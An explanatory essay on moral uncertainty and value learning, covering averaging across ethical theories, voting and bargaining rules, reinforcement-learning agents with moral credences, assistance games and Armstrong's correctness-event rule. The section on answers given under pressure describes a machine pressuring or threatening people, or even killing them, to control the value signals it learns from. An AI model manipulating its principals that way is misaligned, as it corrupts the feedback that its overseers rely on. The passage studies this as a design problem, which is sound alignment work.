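### Weight and scale are interchangeable

Averaging multiplies each theory's scores by a credence, so a change in the credences can cancel a change in the scale. For any two utility functions U₁ and U₂,

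½U₁ + ½U₂ = ⅔(¾U₁) + ⅓(3/2 U₂)

Suppose Carla has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories and scores options by U₁ under the first and U₂ under the second. Dev has a credence of 2/3 in the first theory and 1/3 in the second, but he scores options by (3/4)U₁ and (3/2)U₂. They give every option the same expected choiceworthiness, so they make the same choices. Someone who saw only those choices could not work out how confident either of them was in either theory.

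Evidence does not make Carla's and Dev's choices differ, even though it changes their credences and leaves their scales alone. Suppose a result E has a probability of 0.8 if the first theory is true and 0.2 if the second is. After learning E, Carla has credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and she maximizes 0.8U₁ + 0.2U₂. Dev's credences are 8/9 and 1/9. Multiplied by his scales, they give 2/3 U₁ + 1/6 U₂, which is Carla's function times 5/6, so their choices still match. An observer can learn that E shifted each person's trade-off between the theories by a factor of four, but this measures the strength of the evidence, not their initial credences.

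Nor would it help to offer them bets on E. Before the result, Carla gives E a probability of 0.5 and Dev gives it 0.6. Suppose that an extra pound adds 1 to both U₁ and U₂. Carla will pay up to 50p for a bet that returns £1 if E occurs. Dev thinks that he is more likely to win, but he would usually win in cases where the first theory is true, and he counts a pound for less in those cases. He will also pay up to 50p, since

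⅔ × ¾ × (0.8 − 0.5) + ⅓ × 3/2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0

Only information from outside their choices can distinguish Carla from Dev. If something has the same value whichever theory is true, bets for it reveal credences, but calling its value the same presupposes a common scale. We can instead look at their predictions directly. Dev can tell us that he expects E with a probability of 0.6, and a machine may store its probabilities separately from its values, where its designer can read them. This works when the hypotheses make different predictions, as hypotheses about the Kennedy assassination do. If two moral theories predict the same observations, Carla and Dev will make the same forecasts of what they will observe, and we can distinguish them only by what they report about the theories.

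### Looking for the unit in the theories

If neither theory's ranking provides an exchange rate between their values, something the theories share may provide one. In 2006 the philosopher Jacob Ross suggested finding a pair of possibilities about which two theories do not disagree and using the difference in value between them as the common unit. In 2018 Christian Tarsney defended a related method that uses a source of value both theories recognize, such as pleasure.

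The difficulty is that two theories can agree in several cases, each giving a different exchange rate between their values. In a world with one inhabitant, total and average happiness are the same number, which suggests leaving both scores unscaled and leads to the 99.9999999916% figure. In a world with a fixed population of 6 billion, both theories favor making everyone happier, and matching their scores there means multiplying the average by 6 billion. The person in Hedden's example could then reject the policy with a credence of just over two thirds in the average view.

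Sepielli suggests using connections between moral concepts instead. If two theories recommend the same degree of blame for an act, perhaps they give equal weight to the reasons against it. Hedden replies that theories can disagree about blame for unrelated reasons. A theory might imply that nobody deserves blame because nobody has free will, and still count murder as far worse than a lie.

In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory as having the same amount at stake in each decision, so that its best available option always scores 1 and its worst 0. For Alice, the demanding theory gives the nets 1 and the meal 0, and the lenient theory gives the reverse. Weighted by her credences, the nets score 0.25 and the meal 0.75, so she goes to dinner. With two theories and two options, the rule always selects the option preferred by the more credible theory, as My Favorite Theory does. It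 ignores the possibility that made averaging attractive, that one theory may treat a decision as grave and the other as trivial.

MacAskill instead holds that theories assign acts absolute amounts of choiceworthiness. One object can have more electric charge than another whether we measure charge in coulombs or faradays. Similarly, an act might have more choiceworthiness on one theory than a different act has on another theory, whatever numbers we use. If so, a common scale exists, but Alice still needs a way to measure choiceworthiness, and no instrument does that.

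### Taking the unit from the person who is uncertain

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 to do without comparisons between theories. An agent can spread her credence directly over how valuable an option really is, where "really" means according to the true moral value function, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this reading de dicto, because it concerns whatever fits a description and not some particular function the agent has picked out. If u is the true function, the value of option a is

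E(a) = Σ cr(u(a) = λ) × λ

where λ runs over the values that a might have. Since only one function is the true one, the sum never mixes the units of two theories.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that the sum is well defined but asks how anyone could justifiably arrive at the credences it requires. He imagines a man who can't decide whether to trust W. D. Ross or Peter Singer about eating fish. The man finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing one function and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends maximizing another. Although he is comparing functions rather than theories, he has no reason to think the two functions share a unit, so he still needs an exchange rate.

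Aboodi contrasts him with a woman called Inti, whose doubt comes from her own conflicting intuitions. Animal suffering seems negligible to her beside human concerns, but she suspects that this intuition is prejudiced. Assuming the intuition is sound, she rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. Assuming it is unsound, and keeping the same unit, she still rates avoiding the fish at −1, because her disappointment would be just as bad, but she rates eating it at −6. With a credence of one half in each assumption, eating scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5, and avoiding scores −1. She should eat the fish only if her credence that the intuition is sound is above about 71%.

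Inti's comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses from one unit, and calling them theories would not change that. Similarly, the designer of a meta-utility function is in Inti's position if they write every branch with one unit in mind, but in the position of the man with the blog post and the manuscript if they collect the branches from different sources, each with its own scale.

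Nicholas Makins proposes taking the common unit from the person's desires. His example in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* is a lottery winner choosing between a gift to a malaria charity and a gift to family. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10, and 0.6 in a theory on which they score 40 and 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 424 and the family's is 40, so the less credible theory determines the choice. Makins would use how much the winner would desire to make each gift, supposing a given theory were true, instead of the value that theory assigns to it. If those desires were 30 for the charity and 10 for the family under the first theory, and matched the second theory's scores of 40 and 60, the charity would score 36 and the family 40.

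All these desires belong to one person, so they are already on one scale. They also exist where a theory supplies no numbers. For example, someone can say how much he would want to avoid coveting if the Ten Commandments were true, even though the commandments give it no score. An improbable theory with enormous stakes does not outweigh all the others, as long as the person's concern for it is moderate.

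The drawback is that the answer depends on how much people care. If two lottery winners had the same moral credences and faced the same choice, the one who cared less about distant strangers would have less reason to give to them, even supposing that morality demands it. Makins accepts a role for self-interest because he is asking what is rational for the person. Anyone asking what morality requires of a person who is unsure about it would need a different approach. A machine has no desires until someone gives it some, so its designer would still have to choose the scale.

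Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, goes further and claims that no scale will work. He argues that, on an extremely minimal definition of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty has pathological results. The claim about pathological results applies to every rule for deciding under moral uncertainty, so it gives no reason to prefer voting or bargaining to averaging. A defender of averaging could reply by restricting what counts as a theory. Someone who writes down two scoring functions in the same unit can calculate their average, so Côté's result seems to be a bigger problem for averaging as a general account of moral uncertainty than for a machine with a short list of theories.

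### Votes among theories

Voting among theories needs no common unit, because it can use only their rankings of the options. This is especially useful for theories that rank options without specifying how far apart they are. MacAskill proposed a version of the Borda count, in which an option gets one point from each theory for every option that theory ranks below it, weighted by the credence in that theory. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the method implicitly turns rankings into scores.

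*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes someone who can give $5,000 to a malaria charity, give $4,999 to it, or bomb a school. The Borda count assigns these options 2, 1 and 0 points, as though withholding a dollar were as large a step as going from a donation to a bombing. The paper also uses the case to doubt that anyone should take seriously a theory that only ranks options, since such a theory couldn't express that the bombing is much worse. It recommends representing incomplete theories by sets of scoring functions, which agree on what the theory settles and differ on what it leaves open. For a theory that really does leave open everything except the order, the resulting decision rules would forbid little beyond options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

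### Bargains, and the value of finding out

Another approach could be to model moral uncertainty as bargaining between theories. Nick Bostrom and others have compared a morally uncertain person to a parliament to which each theory sends delegates. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt mention the hope that bargaining might avoid the standard objections both to averaging and to My Favorite Theory.

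One standard way to model a bargain is to choose the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, each raised to a power that represents its influence. Suppose that Alice can divide her £20. The demanding theory's gain is proportional to the share x that she spends on nets, the lenient theory's gain is proportional to the share 1 − x that she spends on dinner, and if the delegates fail to agree the money is lost. With her credences as the powers, she should maximize

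x^0.25 × (1 − x)^0.75

The maximum is at x = 0.25, so she buys one net for £5 and a £15 meal. Multiplying either theory's scores by 10 multiplies every product by the same amount, so she still divides the money the same way. But this kind of bargaining doesn't depend on scale because it ignores how much is at stake, so she would also divide the money the same way whether the nets would save two children or two hundred.

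Another objection is that delegates have no reason to give anything up for moral information. Suppose Alice could find out for certain which theory is correct. If she averages the original scores, her best option without the answer is the nets, at 16. With the answer, she would buy the nets if the demanding theory were correct and the meal otherwise, for an expected score of 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 12 = 19. Averaging therefore makes the answer worth up to 3 points to her.

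But neither delegate expects to gain from the inquiry. The demanding theory has a 25% chance of getting all £20 and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so its expected share is the £5 it already has. The lenient theory's expected share likewise stays at £15. If the inquiry cost £1, both delegates would vote against it. This follows from the rule that a coherent agent can't expect evidence to move its credence in a known direction. For each theory, the expected gain in influence from new evidence equals the expected loss.

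A possible repair is to have each delegate forecast the result as if its own theory were true. The demanding and lenient delegates would then both expect the inquiry to deliver £20, and both would vote for it at almost any cost below £5, whatever it was worth to Alice. She would be acting on two forecasts that can't both come true, neither of which is her own. The repair gives the delegates a motive to investigate, but the amount they would pay no longer measures how useful the answer would be.

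### Reinforcement-learning agents with moral credences

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested some of these ideas on reinforcement learning agents, which try out actions and learn which ones bring the most reward over time. Their agents had a separate choiceworthiness function for each ethical theory instead of a single reward. They acted in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing several.

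The simplest design rewards the agent with the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores. Ecoffet and Lehman reject it as a general solution because the scores may be in different units. If one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets a million times too much weight. They propose summing scores this way only where they are comparable, and otherwise using a voting method based on "proportional say", a principle under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its scale.

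Under Nash voting, their first method, each theory has an equal budget of votes for an episode. At every step, each theory draws on its budget to vote for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting the votes by credence. Training treats the theories as competing players, each trying to maximize its own total score, and aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy.

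The players vote tactically, which causes problems. A player whose theory slightly favors one action can put all its votes on that action, which may prevent a compromise acceptable to every theory. A player whose theory has little at stake in an episode has no reason to save its votes, so raising the stakes for a rival theory may not increase the rival's influence. Ecoffet and Lehman also found that a stable equilibrium was often hard to reach in training.

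Their alternative, variance voting, doesn't allow tactics. It calculates each theory's votes directly from Qᵢ(s, a), the total future score that theory i would assign if the agent took action a in situation s and then kept to its compromise policy. The agent chooses the action that maximizes

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in the theory, μᵢ(s) is its average score for the available actions, and σᵢ measures the typical spread of its scores. Dividing by σᵢ removes the theory's unit.

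In an invented trolley case, an agent can do nothing and let five people die, divert the trolley to a track where it will kill two, or push one man into its path. The agent has a credence of one half in each of two theories.

| | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score | Utilitarian vote | Rule-based vote | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |
| Divert | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
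| Push | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |

Diverting the trolley wins, although it doesn't rank highest under either theory. Multiplying the rule-based scores by 10 would change the winner under plain averaging to doing nothing, but the votes in the table would stay the same.

Because σᵢ comes from all the situations the agent meets, the method can still give a theory more influence in decisions where its stakes are higher. Suppose theories A and B have equal credence and disagree about two decisions. The gap between the options is 1 point in the first decision and 10 in the second under A, and 5 in both under B. B prevails in the first decision and A in the second. This is an advantage over Lockhart's rule, which equalizes the stakes in every decision separately.

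Adding an option that every theory ranks last can change the result of variance voting. For example, the trolley case could include a fourth action, blowing up the station, which the utilitarian theory scores at −100 and the rule-based theory at −5. This widens the spread of the utilitarian theory's scores so much that its differences between the other three actions nearly vanish after the division, and doing nothing now beats diverting by 0.87 to 0.66. Ecoffet and Lehman found Nash voting more resistant to this problem. Some such trade-off was to be expected, because Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting system can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter is a dictator.

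Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that moral uncertainty can curb the extreme behavior that comes from commitment to a single theory. Their experiments show that voting rules can be built into a learning agent, with visible flaws. The agent does not learn ethics in these experiments. The designer sets the credences or takes them from a survey, and they stay fixed however much the agent experiences. Ecoffet and Lehman leave the problem of letting an agent revise them to future research. Each theory's final weight is Cᵢ/σᵢ, which again combines credence and scale into one number, so halving a theory's credence has the same effect on behavior as doubling its measured spread.

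### Credences as shares of a population

Later work on machine ethics often treats a credence as the share of people who support a theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) describes FROBO, a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two burning rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person. The left contains either four people or none, with equal probability. The utilitarian theory has a credence of 0.99 and scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2. The deontological theory, which imposes a near-absolute duty to rescue anyone in evident danger, has a credence of 0.01 and scores the left room at −10,000 and the right at −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room because of a theory that only 1% of people support.

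We could describe the same choice with the credences reversed. If deontology had a credence of 0.99 and scores of about −101 and −10, and utilitarianism had a credence of 0.01 and scores of −99 and −198, the averages would be identical and the robot would appear to follow the majority. The complaint that a fringe theory is in control therefore requires a measure of support that is independent of the robot's choices, such as a head count. Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a weighted median, or with a mean that leaves out the most extreme evaluations. They prove that the median is never fanatical in their sense. With only two theories, though, the median is the evaluation given by whichever theory has more than half the support.

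*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) represents belief in moral theories as an order of priority. The planner considers a lower-priority theory only when those above it leave the choice open. In the paper's example, a utilitarian theory favors stealing insulin and an absolute theory favors waiting. If the absolute theory comes first, the planner waits, however the theories are scaled, but also however many lives the insulin would save. If the two theories have equal priority, the planner needs another way to choose between them.

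*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) lets credences vary with circumstances. Surveys measure support for theories in simplified scenarios, and a theory that requires elaborate predictions may deserve less weight when a robot has little time to compute. For each action, the method multiplies each credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In their example, the left room holds insulin that a blockaded country badly needs, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which scores the left room at 1 and the right at 0. It has a credence of 0.4 in a two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. This theory scores the left room at 4 and the right at 3. Its verdict on the right room has a reliability of 1 because it rests on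 a rule that needs no calculation. The other three verdicts have a reliability of 0.1. Weighted by reliability, the credences for the left room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room they become about 0.13 and 0.87, which gives 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore enters the right room, even though both theories favor the left.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because women were more likely to apply to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil argue that overriding unanimity is therefore not necessarily a fault, though they do not claim that agents should adjust their credences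 in this way.

The comparison with Berkeley is only partly reassuring, because men and women really did apply to different departments, whereas the robot is using two different sets of credences within one comparison. Raising the two-level theory's credence from 0.4 to 0.87 for the right room has the same effect as leaving it at 0.4 and raising the theory's score for that room from 3 to about 6.5. Nobody gave the right room that score, and it would put the right room ahead of the left in the theory's own ranking.

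The robot is really unsure about whether the blockade will last, and it can represent that doubt directly. Suppose it assigns a probability of one half to the blockade ending, which would make the insulin worthless. Act utilitarianism then scores the left room at 0.5, and the two-level theory scores it at 2. If the robot uses credences of 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in the two-level theory for both rooms, the left room averages 1.1 and the right room 1.2. The robot still saves the patient, but the two-level theory now favors doing so, and the robot's credences in the theories have not changed.

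## Machines that treat preferences as hidden facts about people

The rescue robot could assign a probability to a blockade lasting without changing its credences in moral theories. Designers can handle a machine's uncertainty about what people want in the same way. They give the machine one fixed goal, to bring about whatever certain people want. The machine treats "these people want u", where u is a utility function, as a proposition about the world and updates the probability it assigns to this as it learns. The proposition is true in some possible worlds and false in others, so it can have any probability between 0 and 1, and the necessity objection doesn't apply to it.

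### From Dewey's value learners to assistance games

Daniel Dewey suggested value learning in his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. He argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize their reward, and that such agents will often work against people because maximizing reward is not a human goal. According to LessWrong's entry on *value learning*, Dewey proposed an agent that considers all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities.

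*Value learners & wireheading* explains how the agent chooses, using the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or to her workplace. For each action, the agent considers every possible interaction history, a complete record of its actions and observations. It scores the history under each utility function and weights each score by the probability that function would have given that history. It then adds the weighted scores and weights the total by how likely the history is.

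Suppose a delivery to the right address scores 10, a delivery to the wrong one scores 0, and each of the two addresses is equally likely to be right. If the drone picks an address at once, its expected score is 5. It could also ask the customer, which lowers the score by 1. If she always answers truthfully, asking always leads to a delivery to the address she wants. The expected score is then 10 − 1 = 9, so the drone asks.

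Dewey's rule requires a probability for each utility function given each history, and a designer can supply it in more than one way. The designer could stipulate that home delivery is correct whenever the record contains the answer "home", or could treat the record as evidence about what the customer wants, which lies outside the record.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues took the second approach in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes someone's behavior and infers the reward function that the person is maximizing. They saw two flaws in using this method to align a robot with a person. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of someone making coffee would want coffee for itself, so it should instead have the fixed goal of maximizing that person's reward. Second, the method assumes that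 people act as efficiently as they can, which rules out teaching, such as stopping while making coffee to show the robot where the spare beans are.

Their solution is a game between a human, H, and a robot, R, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of world states, S, and a set of actions for each player
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the players' actions
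- a set Θ of possible reward parameters
- a reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the parameter θ
- a probability distribution over the initial state and θ together
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

A draw from the distribution fixes the initial state and θ. The human observes θ but the robot doesn't. At each step, both players observe the state, choose actions, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. The state changes during the game, while θ stays the same. Since the robot's payoff depends on θ, the robot has a reason to learn about it and the human has a reason to teach it, even though the game rewards neither directly.

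Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent who can't observe part of the state. Each state combines a world state s with a parameter value θ, so 100 world states and 10 parameter values give 1,000 states. The researchers also showed that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current world state and the robot's probability distribution over θ, so the robot needs no other record of what the human did.

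In one example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If she acted only for herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected her to act this way would infer that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 90 × 0.52 = 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that takes this as a sign that she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. If the robot interprets her choices this way, her best choice is to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

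Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar effect in a navigation task. A demonstrator who maximized reward taught the robot where the highest reward was, but little else. When the demonstrator instead aimed to teach, they visited both areas of high reward, and the robot formed a better estimate of the whole reward function.

These games are hard to solve because the planner has to choose an action for the human under every possible value of θ. With 3 human actions and 10 possible values of θ, the human has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Their method still finds optimal strategies and allows for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games they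 could then solve, the human again taught the robot, and the robot obtained more reward for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

### The correctness event and the decision rule

A rule from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, covers these designs. Let C(u) be the correctness event, the proposition that u is the utility function the machine should follow. The machine chooses the action a that maximizes

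Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w)

The terms have the following meanings:

- w is a possible world, including what happens after the action.
- e is the evidence the machine has seen so far.
- P(w | e, a) is the probability that w is the actual world, given that evidence and action a.
- u(w) is the score that utility function u gives to world w.
- P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is correct if w is the actual world. For each world, these probabilities add up to 1.

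The inner sum gives each world a single score, and the outer sum averages those scores over the worlds that the action might lead to. The machine doesn't need to store a list of worlds or utility functions if it can estimate the sums. As in any average across utility functions, the scores have to share a unit, which the designer must choose. Armstrong deliberately leaves open how to define what would happen if the machine chose a, so the rule doesn't settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory.

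Armstrong uses "correct" without taking a position on whether there are moral truths. By a moral fact he means any fact that designers have programmed the machine to treat as relevant to its values. He notes that someone who believes in moral truths might prefer to write P(u | w) or simply P(u). But a machine could have any goals and ignore the true morality, if there is one, so C(u) describes how the machine works, not what is really good.

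The rule conditions on worlds, whereas Dewey's conditions on histories. Armstrong comments that Dewey's version doesn't distinguish worlds that differ in ways the agent can't observe. Suppose the customer says "home" in two worlds. In one she means it, and in the other she wants the sandwich at work but is embarrassed to say so in front of a colleague. If the drone can't see the colleague, its history is the same in both worlds, even though a different function is correct in each.

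In an assistance game, the full description of a world includes θ, so P(C(u) | w) is 1 for the utility function that matches θ and 0 for all others. The machine is uncertain only about which world it is in. Armstrong's rule also allows probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. As he points out, a machine could then remain morally uncertain after collecting all the morally relevant information.

An example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) shows why a designer might want this. A man smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. A machine could know everything about him, including what he would want if he knew the truth, and still have no answer to whether it should serve his actual desire or his informed one. Suppose that buying him cigarettes scores 10 under the function based on his actual desire and −20 under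 the one based on his informed desire, while doing nothing scores 0 under both. If the designer gives the first function a probability of 0.3 in this world, buying them scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11, so the machine does nothing. If the probability is 0.8, buying them scores 4, so the machine buys them.

Those probabilities resemble Alice's credences in the demanding and lenient theories more than her beliefs about malaria, because no fact about the smoker would change them. A machine that follows Armstrong's rule can therefore be uncertain both about which world is actual and about which function is correct in a given world.

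### Doubts that no observation can settle

The machine's behavior won't show that second kind of doubt, because the machine maximizes the expected value of the inner sum, U(w), which is a fixed function of the world. In the smoker's case, it acts exactly as if it were certain that buying cigarettes is worth −11.

Arbital has a related example in which the doubt is about an ordinary fact. Someone flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box and then destroys the coin with explosives. The correct utility function is U₁ if it came up heads and U₂ if it came up tails. If the agent believes that it can never find out which, it will act from then on as though its utility function were

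0.5 × U₁ + 0.5 × U₂

Suppose that option A scores 10 under U₁ and 0 under U₂, option B scores 0 and 10, and option C scores 6 under both. A and B each average 5, so the agent always chooses C. No inquiry could reveal how the coin landed, so the agent will devote no resources to finding out.

The sealed coin and the smoker lead to the same kind of behavior for different reasons. In the coin case, each possible world has exactly one correct utility function, but the agent can't get any evidence about which world is actual. The machine serving the smoker may know which world is actual and still be unsure which function is correct there. Some doubts about human preferences are like the coin. If a woman died and left no clue about whether she wanted her letters published, a machine looking after the letters can only act on an average over what she might have wanted.

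A commenter on an earlier post by Armstrong asked whether an agent that learns its values differs at all from one with a fixed utility function over all possible universes. Armstrong answered that every value-learning agent he had considered was equivalent to one with a fixed utility function, except those with one simple design error. He doubted that it was useful to think of them this way, because it doesn't show whether an agent will manipulate its own learning process.

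### Answers that people give under pressure

The same post, Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference*, proposed compensating a machine for every change in its values, to stop it from manipulating what its programmers tell it. One commenter objected that this was unnecessary, and that the machine should instead have beliefs about what is really valuable, represented by a distribution over utility functions on a common scale, and maximize expected utility over its factual and moral uncertainty together. Such a machine could not change what is valuable by influencing what people say, just as someone could not change physical facts by managing the news.

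Armstrong replied that this could go disastrously wrong, because nobody has a good rule for updating moral beliefs. Under a rule that something is bad if and only if a human says so, the machine can prevent anything from being bad by killing all the humans. "Moral facts are not physical facts", he wrote. Designers would want the rule to refer to what people would say freely, without pressure or manipulation, but would then have to define those terms.

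The commenter answered that a Bayesian can't change the facts by controlling what evidence it receives, unless the facts depend on that evidence. In the natural model, people say something is bad because they don't want it, but pressure can also make them say so. If the machine knows it has applied enough pressure to get that answer whatever the person wants, it learns nothing from the answer about what they want. In causal modeling terms, the pressure screens off the want from the answer.

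For example, suppose the sandwich drone has a credence of 0.5 that the customer wants home delivery, and that she sometimes misspeaks even when nobody pressures her. Mild pressure might be a remark that most customers choose home delivery, and strong pressure might be a threat to keep the sandwich unless she says "home".

| | Asked freely | Mild pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "home" if she wants home | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1 |
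| Chance of "home" if she wants work | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Credence that she wants home after she says "home" | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Credence that she wants work after she says "work" | 0.9 | 0.94 | She never says it |
| Chance that the drone goes to the right address | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.5 |

The middle figure in the third row comes from Bayes's rule:

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.58

Under strong pressure, both explanations predict the answer equally well, so the drone's credence stays at 0.5. Under mild pressure, an answer that goes against the pressure is better evidence than one given without pressure, but it is also rarer. Overall, pressure only makes the drone more likely to fly to the wrong address, so the drone has a reason to ask as neutrally as possible.

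The result would be different if the designer had stipulated that whichever address she names is correct. Suppose the home address is closer, which saves the drone 1 point. If the drone asks without threatening her, she gives each answer half the time, and it averages 10.5 points. If it threatens her, she always says "home", and it scores 11.

Another participant doubted that recognizing pressure was as simple as the commenter had suggested. A machine can discount people's answers if it knows that it has interfered with what they say and not with what they want. But when it is modeling a human mind, it may be hard to tell where it interfered. The commenter conceded that no existing system could make such inferences reliably, but held that a model with the same structure could once its predictions were good enough. The hard part would be identifying which part of the model represents what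 people want. Designers wouldn't have to define pressure precisely, because describing one environment free of it would be enough.

That reply meets part of Armstrong's objection. If the drone can predict how people respond to threats, it can work out, without a definition of "unpressured", that a threat makes an answer worthless. But its predictions still have to be right. Suppose the noise of the drone's rotors has the same effect as mild pressure, making customers agree to whatever the drone suggests first, and the drone's model leaves this out. When a customer says "home", the drone's credence will rise to 0.9 when it should rise only to 0.58. The drone will be overconfident, but it will have no motive to make the noise to get that answer, since in its model the noise changes nothing.

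The argument also depends on wants existing before the conversation and on the machine being unable to alter them, which is doubtful for human preferences. It may also require a more advanced machine than early designers can build. According to a further comment, the machine must believe that nothing it does affects what its designers define as the true utility function, and a safe definition would require a very advanced machine. With a simpler machine, designers would find it much easier to refer to the value of an input field that the programmers control. The machine can affect that field, so the designers need some other way to keep it from trying.

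### What behavior can't reveal

Even if nobody presses the customer, the drone needs to know how often people misspeak. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a store shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Knowing that he hates anchovies would favor the second explanation, but a machine that sees only his purchases can't work out his tastes, however many purchases it observes. If Ben buys anchovies on 14% of his trips and tuna on the rest, he may sometimes want anchovies, or he may sometimes mistake them for tuna.

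| Trips on which Ben wants anchovies | Trips on which he takes the wrong can | Trips on which he buys anchovies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 0% | 14% | 14% |
| 90% | 95% | 14% |

The last row describes a man who usually wants anchovies and nearly always fails to get them. This explanation is absurd, but it predicts his purchases as well as the other two. In 2018 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that any behavior has conflicting explanations like these, and that choosing the simplest one doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible ones. People reject the last row because they already assume that shoppers usually take what they want. Designers have to give the machine some similar assumption.

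A common assumption is that people are "noisily" rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe versions in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If two options are worth 2 and 1, someone chooses the better one e²/(e² + e¹) = 73% of the time. If the options were worth 4 and 2, she would choose the better one 88% of the time. But someone with the larger values and twice as much noise would also choose it 73% of the time, so no one can infer from her choices alone how much is at stake for her. The assumption also treats errors as random, while many human errors, such as putting off a visit to the doctor, are systematic.

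More observation and computing power don't remove the need for such an assumption. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a project that aims only to define the behavior people would want from an AI system, assuming infinite computing power and unlimited questions to a human. Even then, the machine needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better than they do for themselves. One suggestion is to assume that any action may be a mistake but that people are right about how they want their lives to go, though they could be wrong about that too. For example, someone might say she doesn't want a machine to try to change her mind, yet be better off hearing its arguments.

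Assistance games also assume that the human knows θ. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* describes someone who tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. The person then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgust and lowers that estimate. Next, the person hears that they are very healthy, which matters to someone who already values health. The essay treats people as having beliefs about their own values, and ordinary factual evidence can change those beliefs. If that is right, a robot that takes the first bite as a report of a fixed θ will be too sure of what it has learned and might serve escamoles every day as a result.

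### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things that they never get a chance to show in their behavior. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He calls predicting such values from a limited sample the value generalization problem. It becomes more serious as machines become more capable, because they can affect more outcomes, including some that have never happened before.

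Statistical methods can solve part of the problem. For example, Spotify can use the tastes of similar listeners to predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like. But data about other people is less reliable for very personal situations, and there is none for an unprecedented catastrophe.

De Font-Reaulx argues that human values are less messy than AI researchers tend to assume, because people value many things as a means to others. He represents this with a network of causes and effects, as the person herself believes them to be. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value, r(o), plus the difference it makes to the other outcomes she cares about:

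V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

In a simplified version, Impact(o, x) is the expected value of x or its absence if o occurs, minus the same quantity if o doesn't occur.

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she believes vaccination lowers her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. The impact of vaccination is then −10 − (−30) = 20. If a sore arm has an intrinsic value of −2, being vaccinated is worth 18 to her.

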